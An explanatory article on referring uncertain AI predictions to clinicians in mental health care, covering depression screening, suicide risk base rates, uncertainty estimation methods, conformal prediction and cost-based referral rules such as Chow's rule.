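# Referring uncertain AI predictions to clinicians in mental health care

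## What it means to refer an uncertain prediction to a clinician

A prediction model in mental health care uses information about a patient, such as questionnaire answers, a recorded interview or a medical record, to estimate, for example, the probability that the patient has depression or that a treatment will work. Referral means handing a case to a clinician to decide instead of acting on the model's prediction. Computer scientists often call this deferral. Referring uncertain cases and using the model for the rest is called selective prediction. The cases in which the model's prediction is used are called retained cases, and the share of all cases that goes to clinicians is the referral rate.

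Suppose a woman fills in the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) at her general practice. It scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off is 10. She scores 11. Most of her points come from poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, and she has a thyroid condition that could account for all three symptoms. A model estimates from her answers that the probability of major depression is 48%.

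Scores near hers are hard for anyone to interpret. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled results from 44,503 people. Those with major depression averaged 13 points and those without averaged 4, but scores varied enough that the two groups overlapped in the middle. A yes-or-no output with a cutoff at 50% would record the woman as not depressed, though one answer a point higher might have reversed that. A rule that refers everyone between, for instance, 35% and 65% would send her to a clinician instead.

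The referral helps her only if the clinician knows, or can find out, something the model lacked. Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, describe how this works at a Danish online treatment service. Psychologists there had the same questionnaires as the model, plus the patients' free-text answers. They then held semi-structured interviews and took ambiguous cases to a clinical conference. An interview with the woman might establish that she has lost interest in everything she used to enjoy, or that the bad nights began with the thyroid trouble. Lin (2026) observes in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* that a referred patient is neither detected nor missed until someone reviews her. If she waits four months for the interview, the referral does nothing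 for her in that time except spare her a wrong label.

### What the models predict

Depression screening is one of several tasks. In *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, Popat and Ive (2023) worked on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from transcripts of people describing a picture, and depression from hospital discharge summaries. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, Riad, Denais and colleagues (2024) used smartphone recordings of French adults saying how they felt and slept, and let the model abstain when its prediction was too uncertain. In *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, Van Opstal, Kia and colleagues (2024) forecast whether patients with a first episode of psychosis would be in remission after four or ten weeks of treatment. Other models try to forecast relapse, a mental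 health crisis, self-harm or suicide.

A longer interview can help a clinician settle an uncertain diagnosis, but it may not improve an uncertain forecast. A patient either meets the manual's criteria for major depression today or does not, and the interview can bring out more of the relevant facts. No interview can reveal whether a patient will relapse in March. The clinician can learn about his housing, his drinking and whether he takes his medication, but the resulting forecast may still be no better than the model's.

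### Three ways to divide the work

Studies of referral do not all have the same arrangement in mind, and the differences decide who catches an error.

Under *split decisions*, the model decides the cases it keeps and the clinician decides the rest. Popat and Ive assume this arrangement and compare the model to a junior doctor who passes the harder patients to a specialist. Because nobody reviews the cases the model keeps, this arrangement saves the most clinical time, but it also lets a confident error reach the patient unchecked.

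Under *open advice*, the clinician decides about every patient and always sees the model's output, ideally with some indication of how certain it is. Kelly and colleagues designed a display that plots a spread of predictions for each possible treatment, where overlapping curves indicate that the choice is close. Van Opstal and colleagues sort predictions into seven grades from "definite no-remission" to "definite remission". Three of the grades include the word "unsure", and a clinician who sees one can disregard the prediction and ask a colleague or gather more information. The risk is automation bias. People tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, so a clinician may abandon a correct judgment because the model's output differs.

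Under *filtered advice*, the clinician again decides about every patient but sees only the outputs that pass a test of reliability. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement with hospital clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. When the system withheld a prediction, it displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. Withholding a wrong prediction keeps it from misleading the clinician. But a clinician who knows that a model has withheld a prediction is in a different position from one who never had a model, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that simulations of referral usually treat the two as the same.

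Experts disagree about whether split decisions are acceptable in mental health care. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* asked a group of them the general question of whether a human must always be in the loop. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, answered that AI should never operate independently of clinical judgment, which would rule out split decisions. Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, would match the supervision to the task, with little for booking a follow-up and a great deal for a definitive diagnosis. Hank Greely, a law professor, placed the burden of proof on those who promote AI but would remove the human wherever the evidence showed that care was at least as good without one. They had therapy chatbots in mind as much as screening models. Barron's test is hard to apply to a retained case in depression screening, because a "no" from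 a questionnaire model looks like a minor administrative result but may mean that nobody asks the patient again.

### Uncertainty and danger

The woman's 48% prediction is uncertain because her answers fit two explanations. This is data uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty in the technical literature), which comes from ambiguous or noisy information about the patient. Training the model on another hundred thousand questionnaires would not remove it, but a different kind of information might. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) arises when the training data include few similar patients. For example, a model that analyzes recorded speech and was trained mostly on people under 60 could give an uncertain prediction for a man of 84, even if a clinician found nothing puzzling about him. More data from older people would reduce this uncertainty.

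The distinction affects what a clinician can add. A clinician who only rereads the woman's nine answers is no better placed than the model, so her referral has to lead to an interview. For the man, it may be enough for an experienced clinician to listen to the same recording. A single probability does not show which of the two situations applies. It may not even look uncertain, since a model can return 97% for a patient unlike anyone in its training data.

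Many services use risk-triggered escalation, which means sending a patient to a clinician because the predicted danger is high, whether or not the model is unsure. Suicide prevention has long worked this way. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, describe how hospitals respond to a high-risk label with priority for admission, close observation by nurses or more urgent treatment in the community. Studies of prediction models for this purpose commonly classify the top 5% of scores as high risk.

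When an outcome is rare, a rule that refers uncertain predictions and a rule that refers high-risk patients can disagree. About 0.5% of patients die by suicide in the year after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, according to the figures that Spittal and colleagues use. Suppose a model gives a discharged patient a 5% probability of dying by suicide that year. His risk is ten times the average, so a risk rule would send him to a clinician at once. A rule that refers only predictions close to 50%, as in the woman's case, would not refer him, because the model gives him a 95% chance of not dying by suicide. If another patient's estimate is 0.3% only because her record is nearly empty, the risk rule would not refer her either. Evidence that one of these rules works is therefore not evidence that the other does, although patients referred under either rule are often described as "flagged".

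### Accuracy, calibration and rare outcomes

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. For the PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10, both are about 85% when judged against semi-structured interviews, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*. The two can also differ widely. *SIGMA* (2026) presents a model that estimates depression severity from clinical interviews. At the usual cut-off, its specificity is 90% but its sensitivity is only 59%. Its predictions cluster towards the middle of the scale, and the people it missed included three whose own questionnaire scores were between 16 and 19, well above the cut-off.

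A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of patients given a probability of 30% have the outcome. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell patients apart. A model that gave everybody the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration either. Lin compared two language models that ranked interviewees almost equally well by likelihood of depression. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive on a questionnaire, the first would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the second would flag 80 and miss one, because its scores were higher relative to the cut-off. A rule that refers everyone scored between 35% and 65% depends on the scores themselves, so a badly calibrated model refers the wrong people even if its ranking is excellent.

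The base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome, affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. When the base rate is low, most alarms can be false even if the model's sensitivity and specificity seem good. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients will have the outcome, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 80 of the 100 patients who will have the outcome and wrongly flags 990 (10%) of the 9,900 who will not. Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, or about 7.5%, are correct.

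Spittal and colleagues collected one-year base rates for several populations. The table shows the same hypothetical model applied to 10,000 people from some of them, on the generous assumption that it is equally accurate in every population.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | about 1 | 1,000 | 0.08% |
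| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| The worked example | 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 520 | 935 | 36% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 1,280 | 840 | 60% |

In the worked example, if alarms trigger escalation, clinicians must see 1,070 people to reach 80 who will have the outcome. The other 20 are among the 8,930 whom the model cleared. Referral for uncertainty could reach some of them, but only if the model's predictions for them were uncertain rather than confidently wrong. Team accuracy, the share of correct decisions over all cases, can also be a misleading score, because it may be very high even when a service misses every patient it is meant to find. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of these patients, compared with 89.9% for the model in the example.

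Common outcomes also make a model look better than it is. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue (2026)* tested a model on people who had sought help, most of whom scored above the cut-off. Calling all of them depressed would have been right 80% of the time, while the model's alarms were right 91% of the time. Study design can also produce a high base rate. Spittal and colleagues warn about case-control studies, which often take equal numbers of people with and without the outcome. Half the sample then has an outcome that may affect one person in a hundred on the ward, so the share of correct alarms is far higher than it would be in any clinic.

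### When the experts disagree

All of these measures need a correct answer to compare with, and for most psychiatric diagnoses no laboratory test provides one. In the American Academy's collection, Barron contrasts the cardiologist, who adjusts a drug using a blood pressure reading that anyone can check, with the psychiatrist, who has to rely on trained judgment both to take the measurement and to interpret it.

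Clinicians often diagnose the same case differently. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose written cases from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors given the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement varied widely between cases. Of the doctors who read the depression case, 88% chose a depressive disorder, and agreement was higher still for the bipolar case. For one case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 37% chose schizophrenia and 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. Boberg and colleagues regard the 55% figure as close to an upper bound because the doctors had identical information, which colleagues seldom have in practice.

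The high agreement on depression is little reassurance about patients like the woman at 48%, because hers is not a textbook case. When clinicians assessed real patients in the field trials for the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, their agreement on depression was 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Anxiety is a frequent complication, and Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that it and other accompanying conditions leave the diagnosis uncertain in as many as 40% of depression cases.

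Lin ran 880 combinations of language model, prompt and scoring method over the same 189 interviews. Half of the combinations classified one participant as positive, though that participant had mild symptoms, below the screening threshold. The model a service chooses partly determines which patients get predictions near even odds, and so which patients the service refers.

When a panel of psychiatrists would split evenly on a case, referring the patient to one of them yields one opinion, perhaps a well-considered one, but it cannot be treated as the correct answer that the model failed to find. Seniority does not obviously help. Boberg and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between psychiatrists and trainees, or between doctors with fewer than five years' experience and those with more than fifteen. Disagreement among experts also affects the data that researchers use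 to judge referral. The expert teams who labelled the depression records that Popat and Ive used disagreed on roughly one case in ten. In the Danish data, the correct treatment was defined as the one the psychologists had chosen, so a model that chose differently was counted as wrong, even where another psychologist might have agreed with it.

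## How a model's uncertainty about a patient is estimated

A service that refers uncertain cases needs a numerical estimate of each prediction's uncertainty. Several methods produce one, but they do not all measure the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviews 53 papers that applied such methods, mostly to recordings of the brain, heart and muscles. The same formulas apply to questionnaires and interview transcripts, but a method that does well on heart recordings may do worse on these.

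### The model's own probability

A neural network that sorts patients into "depressed" and "not depressed" first computes a raw score for each answer. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Here $f_c$ is the raw score for answer $c$, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The simplest measure of uncertainty is the highest of these probabilities. For the woman with a 48% probability of depression, the highest is 52%, for "not depressed", so the prediction is about as uncertain as a yes-or-no prediction can be.

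This measure requires no extra computation, but de Jong and colleagues point out that it captures only data uncertainty. Training produces one network with one boundary between the two groups. Where depressed and non-depressed people gave similar answers, the network learns to output probabilities near 50%. The boundary also extends into regions with no training data, and a patient far from it gets a high probability even if the training data included nobody like him. The man of 84 could get a 97% prediction this way.

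Networks also tend to be overconfident about patients who resemble those they were trained on. The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same constant before the softmax step. Engineers choose the constant using patients left out of training, so that the probabilities match observed frequencies. With a constant of 2, a prediction of 97% becomes 85%, and one of 70% becomes 60%. Under a rule that refers everyone between 35% and 65%, the patient at 70% would now go to a clinician. But if the service refers a fixed share of patients, such as the least certain 15%, scaling doesn't change who is referred, because it leaves the patients in the same order of certainty.

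### Several predictions for one patient

Model uncertainty shows up when several networks that fit the training data about equally well give different predictions for the same patient.

One way to get several predictions is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one part. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same patient through the network many times. Each run uses a different part of the network and gives a slightly different probability. A network that already uses dropout doesn't need retraining, but the method can take 50 or 100 times as much computing as a single prediction. That may rule it out for continuous heart monitoring, though it hardly matters for a questionnaire that a patient fills in once.

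The other common method is a deep ensemble, a group of separate networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Training them takes a lot of computation, so most ensembles have only five to ten networks. De Jong and colleagues consider ensembles the best available method for estimating model uncertainty, partly because they did better than dropout in tests on heart and breathing recordings that differed from the training data. Training a simple regression model twice on the same data gives the same model, so engineers can instead train each copy on a different random subset of the patients.

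The next step is to turn the spread of predictions into a number. Suppose $M$ networks give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ that a patient is depressed, with a mean of $\bar p$. The entropy of a single probability, in bits, is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at complete certainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the three measures that researchers usually derive from it:

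$$\text{predictive entropy} = h(\bar p)$$

$$\text{expected entropy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

$$\text{mutual information} = \text{predictive entropy} - \text{expected entropy}$$

Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and researchers use it to estimate data uncertainty. Mutual information is the difference between the two. It is zero when the networks agree and grows as they diverge, so researchers use it to estimate model uncertainty. The table shows all three for an ensemble of five networks.

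| Predictions of the five networks | Mean | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.74 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |

When there are only two possible answers, predictive entropy ranks patients by how close their mean probability is to 50%. Referring everyone with a mean probability between 35% and 65% is therefore the same as referring everyone with an entropy above 0.93 bits. Neither rule distinguishes the first patient in the table from the second.

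Patients with these two kinds of uncertainty may need different things, though. When all five networks predict 50%, each has learned that about half the people with these answers are depressed. The patient then needs new information, such as an interview or, for the woman with the thyroid condition, a blood test. When the predictions range from 10% to 90%, the training data were not enough to establish what the answers mean. A clinician who has treated similar patients may be able to help without new information, and a better model would help later patients. A service using either measure would not refer the patient at 97%. That is fine if what the networks have learned is true, but they may all have the same gap in their training data.

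### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

De Jong and colleagues describe a similar proposal for sleep recordings, in which a clinician would reassess the record if model uncertainty was high and the patient would have a new recording if data uncertainty was high. They conclude that current methods cannot support it. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are correlated across patients, and when data uncertainty is high, the methods largely fail to detect model uncertainty. The estimate of data uncertainty also comes from an imperfect model, so a clinician may well interpret a record better than the model does, even when the estimate implies that nobody could.

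Wimmer and colleagues object to the measures themselves. If nothing were known about a patient, every probability from 0 to 1 would be equally plausible, and model uncertainty should be at its maximum. But mutual information in that case is only about 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the networks give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1. The 0.26 bits in the table is therefore close to the value for complete ignorance, though it may look like modest disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues add that five or ten networks are a coarse sample of all the networks that could fit the data, which makes estimates of model uncertainty especially unreliable.

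Data uncertainty also depends on what information the model receives. A model given only the woman's total score of 11 cannot distinguish her from someone whose 11 points come from low mood and hopelessness, but given all nine answers and enough training data, it might learn to. De Jong and colleagues similarly note that filtering a signal or using fewer measurements turns model uncertainty into data uncertainty. So even a correct estimate of data uncertainty means only that the answer cannot be determined from these particular inputs.

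It is also unclear how closely a model's uncertainty follows human doubt. In *Hesitation is defeat?*, Manzo and Ive (2025) trained a language model to detect fluid in the lungs from written chest X-ray reports, using both dropout and ensembles. The model's uncertainty correlated modestly with signs of doubt in the reports, such as hedged wording or disagreement between two programs that label reports automatically. This was a weak test because the labelling programs stood in for doctors, but it gives little reason to assume that clinicians would hesitate over the cases where a model is uncertain.

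Separating the two may not matter much for a service that only needs to decide whom to refer. Only one paper in de Jong and colleagues' review compared the mean probability with the spread of predictions for deciding when to withhold a prediction, and the mean gave the larger gain in accuracy. They recommend that researchers always compare an elaborate method with the plain probability from a single network, which is often quite good.

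### Evidential models

An evidential model outputs a distribution over probabilities in a single run, without dropout or an ensemble. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, built one to detect stress, suicidal thoughts and depression in written text. For each possible answer $k$, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which can be zero but not negative. With $K$ possible answers, the other quantities follow:

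$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad \text{belief}_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}$$

The values $e_k + 1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The distribution narrows as the total evidence grows.

If the network finds no evidence for either "depressed" or "not depressed", $S$ is 2, the uncertainty is 1, and each has a probability of 50%. If it finds 9 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 50%, but $S$ is 20 and the uncertainty falls to 0.1. The first result might suit a patient unlike anyone in the training data, and the second might suit the woman, whose answers fit two explanations. De Jong and colleagues call the first case vacuity and the second dissonance, and think clinicians may find them easier to interpret than the usual distinction between model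 and data uncertainty. They also caution that evidential models have known weaknesses in representing model uncertainty.

Ruan and colleagues' model combines several readings of the same text. One captures its general meaning, and the others come from a language model instructed separately to analyze symptoms, emotions and patterns of thought. This is meant to catch cases such as a person who writes that everything is "going well" but describes things that contradict it. A formula called Dempster's rule merges the readings on the assumption that they are independent. If two readings each assign 0.6 to depression and leave 0.4 uncertain, the combined belief in depression is 0.84 and the uncertainty falls to 0.16. That would be reasonable if the readings came from separate sources of information about a patient, but they all come from the same text, so one misleading sentence can count several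 times and the uncertainty can shrink without any new evidence. Ruan and colleagues still report that their uncertainty estimates matched actual errors better than the comparison models' estimates did.

### Confidence from language models

Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that a language model that answers in text assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, not to a diagnosis. Suppose a model has to answer whether a patient is depressed, and assigns 30% to "yes", 25% to "probably", 20% to "no" and the rest to other words. The probability of depression is not simply 30%. One solution is to fix a list of permitted answers, calculate the probability of each, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%. If the list contains only "yes" and "no", depression gets 60%. If it also contains "probably", counted as a yes, depression gets 73%.

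Calculating these figures requires the model's internal probabilities, which a service that rents a commercial model may not be able to see. The service can instead ask the model to state how confident it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tries to train models so that these statements match their internal confidence. But a model whose statements match its internal confidence could still mislead a clinician if that confidence is too high.

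Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Tang and Chen reviewed medical studies and concluded that a model's stated confidence and internal probabilities both reveal little about whether its answer is right. They blame the later stages of training, which make models more accurate but also inflate their confidence.

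The most important requirement for referral is that a model's confidence drops when a case becomes less clear. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested this by adding progressively stronger cues of uncertainty to clinical questions. Every model's confidence stayed high, even with the strongest cues. Only GPT-5 was comparatively well calibrated, with confidence slightly below its accuracy, but its confidence did not fall meaningfully either. A rule that refers low-confidence cases would therefore have missed many of the deliberately ambiguous cases. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and may behave differently.

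Tang and Chen trained a model to give probabilities over a fixed list of answers and compared it with a version of the same model that wrote its answers as text. The two were similarly accurate on most tasks, but the fixed-list model's calibration error was lower by as much as a factor of ten. The tasks all involved medical images. The fixed-list model also received more detailed training, so the format may not explain the whole improvement.

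### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use any of these measures to produce a set of possible answers designed to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the common version, split conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

A service first sets aside a calibration set, for example 499 past patients whose diagnoses clinicians have established and whose records were not used to train the model. It gives each patient a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A depressed patient whom the model gave an 80% probability of depression scores 0.2, and one whom it gave 30% scores 0.7. The service then chooses an error level, say 10%, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position $0.9 \times (499 + 1) = 450$. If a new patient resembles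 the old ones, her score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it will not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the 450th score is 0.62. For each new patient, the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 38%. A patient with an 80% probability of depression gets the single answer "depressed". The woman gets both answers, because 48% and 52% are above 38%, so the service refers her. In this simple form, conformal prediction amounts to referring everyone whose probability of depression falls in a band around 50%, but the model's record on past patients determines the width of the band.

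A prediction set can also be empty. If the threshold were 0.4, an answer would need a probability of at least 60%, and the woman would get neither. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) treat both empty sets and sets with both answers as referrals. They interpret an empty set as a sign that the case is unlike the known ones, but whether it is one depends on the score. With the score above, patients with probabilities near 50% get the empty sets, even if they closely resemble known cases. One of the paper's examples instead uses the distance to the nearest known case with the same label. Under that score, the man of 84 might be far from both the depressed and the non-depressed patients and get an empty set for that reason.

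The same approach works for symptom scores. *Conformal Depression Prediction* (Li and Zhou, 2024) applies it to models that estimate the severity of depression from a person's face, so that they output a range of scores. The method doesn't require retraining the model. A service could refer anyone whose range includes the screening cut-off to a clinician.

### What the conformal guarantee means

For a new patient with information $X$ and true answer $Y$, the guarantee for the prediction set $C(X)$ at an error level $\alpha$ is

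$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The probability is an average over new patients and over the calibration sets the service might have drawn. The guarantee holds only if new patients are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, meaning roughly that they come from the same population and that their order makes no difference. It no longer holds if the service starts seeing a different kind of patient.

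The guarantee is an average across patients and does not apply to an individual patient. Sets that contain the correct answer for 90% of patients overall could do so for 95% of the four-fifths who are under 60 and 70% of the rest. Hullman and colleagues criticize applied papers that describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Even *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), an introduction to the method, interprets a set of two diseases at the 95% level as meaning that the patient has one of them with 95% probability.

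Rare outcomes make this worse, because a model of suicide after psychiatric discharge would easily meet a 90% guarantee by giving every patient the single answer "no", without identifying anyone at risk. A variation called Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately, so that the guarantee holds on average within each group. The groups can be men and women, age bands, or people with and without the outcome. But calibrating for patients who die by suicide requires data on enough past suicides.

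Small calibration sets are a problem even for common conditions, because a service has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give a correction. To be 95% sure that the true error rate is at most 10%, a service with 499 calibration patients would have to set the error level at about 4.5%. With 5,000 patients, it could set it at 8.3%. With fewer than 150, the correction exceeds 10 percentage points, so no error level would give that assurance.

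A 10% error level applies to all patients, including those the service refers, but it is easily misread as a limit on the share of single answers that are wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 600 get a single answer and 400 get both. Up to 100 of the 1,000 sets may lack the true answer. A set with both answers always contains the true one, so all the errors must be among the 600 single answers, and up to 16.7% of those may be wrong. The misreading matters most for split decisions, where nobody reviews the retained cases.

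Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues proved the general formula for two possible answers:

$$\text{error rate among single answers} = \frac{\alpha - \text{share of empty sets}}{\text{share of single answers}}$$

Empty sets lower the error rate among the single answers, because each one counts towards the 10% of errors even though the service refers that patient anyway. If 50 of the 1,000 patients had empty sets and 600 still had single answers, that rate would be 8.3%.

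A stricter error level has limited benefit because the sets grow and fewer patients get a single answer. If only 400 of the 1,000 patients got a single answer at a 5% error level and none got an empty set, up to 12.5% of those single answers could still be wrong. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method intended to produce more single answers at the same error level. In a yes-or-no task with no empty sets, that would reduce referrals and lower the error rate among cases not referred.

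A service can estimate this error rate before it knows anyone's true diagnosis, because the formula uses only the chosen error level and a count of each kind of set. If the calibration set is fixed, the service should use the corrected error level. The estimate covers all single answers together, so the rate may be higher among patients whose single answer was "no".

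## Rules for deciding which cases go to the clinician

An uncertainty estimate ranks patients, but which of them should see a clinician also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, what a referral costs, and whether the clinician would do better than the model on the referred cases.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned a penalty to each type of error and another to rejection, in which the machine does not name a character. In 1970 he published what is now called Chow's rule, under which a system refers a case when the expected penalty for its best prediction is higher than the penalty for referral.

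Suppose that every wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs $c$. If a patient's probability of depression is $p$, the answer "not depressed" costs $p$ on average, because it is wrong whenever she is depressed. The answer "depressed" costs $1-p$. The service should refer her if both costs are higher than $c$, which means

$$c < p < 1 - c$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the service refers everyone whose probability is between 20% and 80%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the model's probabilities only need to be accurate around the two limits. The band from 35% to 65% in the earlier examples corresponds to a referral cost of 0.35, about a third of the harm of a wrong answer. If the referral cost is 0.5 or more, the rule refers nobody, because deciding by coin toss has an average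 cost of only 0.5.

### When a missed case is worse than a false alarm

In depression screening, a missed case and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Suppose that the penalty is 10 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral, and that the clinician always reaches the correct diagnosis. The table shows the expected penalty of each action for five patients.

| Probability of depression | Answer "not depressed" | Answer "depressed" | Refer | Cheapest action |
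|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | "Not depressed" |
| 9% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 48% | 4.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 60% | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | "Depressed" |

If a missed case costs $m$ and a false alarm costs $f$, the service should refer patients for whom

$$\frac{c}{m} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{f}$$

With these values, the referral band runs from 5% to 50%. A rule that refers only patients between 35% and 65% would get three of the five wrong. It would record the patients at 9% and 20% as not depressed, and it would use an appointment on the patient at 60%. The patient at 9% gains the most from referral, because recording her as depressed would be about as bad for her as recording her as not depressed. The woman at 48% from the earlier example only just qualifies for referral.

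This also narrows the gap between referral for uncertainty and risk-triggered escalation. A rule centred on 50% would not refer the man with a 5% probability of suicide in the year after discharge. If the penalty for missing a suicide is 100 and the other penalties stay the same, the band starts at 0.5%, and he is well inside it. But the calculation unrealistically assumes that the clinician can always tell which patients will die by suicide.

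Somebody has to choose these costs, and the choice can be built into training. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that assigns emergency department patients to levels of urgency. The penalty for an error grows with the number of levels the model is off by, and it is heavier when the model underestimates urgency. The model learns to give low confidence to cases with a high expected penalty, and it refers any case below a confidence threshold. Its confidence also depends on how complete the record is and whether the measurements and written notes indicate the same level. A design like this could refer a patient whose predicted risk is low only because her record is nearly empty, which Chow's rule would not do.

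### Errors in the probabilities and by the clinician

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. Suppose a model gives a probability of 4% to a group of patients of whom 10% are depressed. With the costs above, the rule classifies them all as not depressed, at an average cost of 1 per patient, when a referral would have cost 0.5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimated probabilities make the rule suboptimal and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer.

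*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a related method for yes-or-no predictions. Engineers look for the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest total cost, and this worked better than Chow's rule in several comparisons on real data. For the group at 4%, the search would move the lower threshold below 4%. But the method needs data from enough past patients with a known diagnosis, and the thresholds may not suit a different population.

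The assumption of a perfect clinician matters even more. Suppose that the clinician misses 20% of depressed patients and wrongly diagnoses 10% of the others. The cost of a referral is then

$$0.5 + 10 \times 0.2\,p + 1 \times 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.6 + 1.9\,p$$

The band shrinks from 5–50% to about 7–14%. For the woman at 48%, a referral now has an expected cost of 1.51, compared with 0.52 for automatically answering "depressed". The referral has the higher cost because this clinician misses one in five cases, while an automatic "depressed" never misses one. A service that finds this result unacceptable has probably set the cost of a false alarm too low, perhaps by leaving out the effects of unnecessary medication.

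### Team accuracy and the break-even point

A simpler measure is team accuracy, which treats all errors as equally bad. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) defines a team's total loss as the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's loss on the rest. In terms of accuracy, with a referral rate $r$:

$$A_{\text{team}} = (1-r)\,A_{\text{model, retained}} + r\,A_{\text{clinician, referred}}$$

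Suppose a model's predictions are correct for 800 of 1,000 patients (80%), and the service refers the 200 cases with the least certain predictions to clinicians. The model would have been right on 120 of those (60%), so it is right on 680 of the other 800 (85%).

| Clinician's accuracy on the 200 referred patients | Correct among retained | Correct among referred | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
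| 100% | 680 | 200 | 88% |
| 75% | 680 | 150 | 83% |
| 60% | 680 | 120 | 80% |
| 50% | 680 | 100 | 78% |

Subtracting the model's own accuracy from the team's gives the gain from referral:

$$\text{gain} = r\,\big(A_{\text{clinician, referred}} - A_{\text{model, referred}}\big)$$

Referral improves accuracy only if the clinician is more accurate on the referred patients than the model would have been. Here the model would have been right for 60% of them, so a clinician who is right less often than that makes the service less accurate than the model alone.

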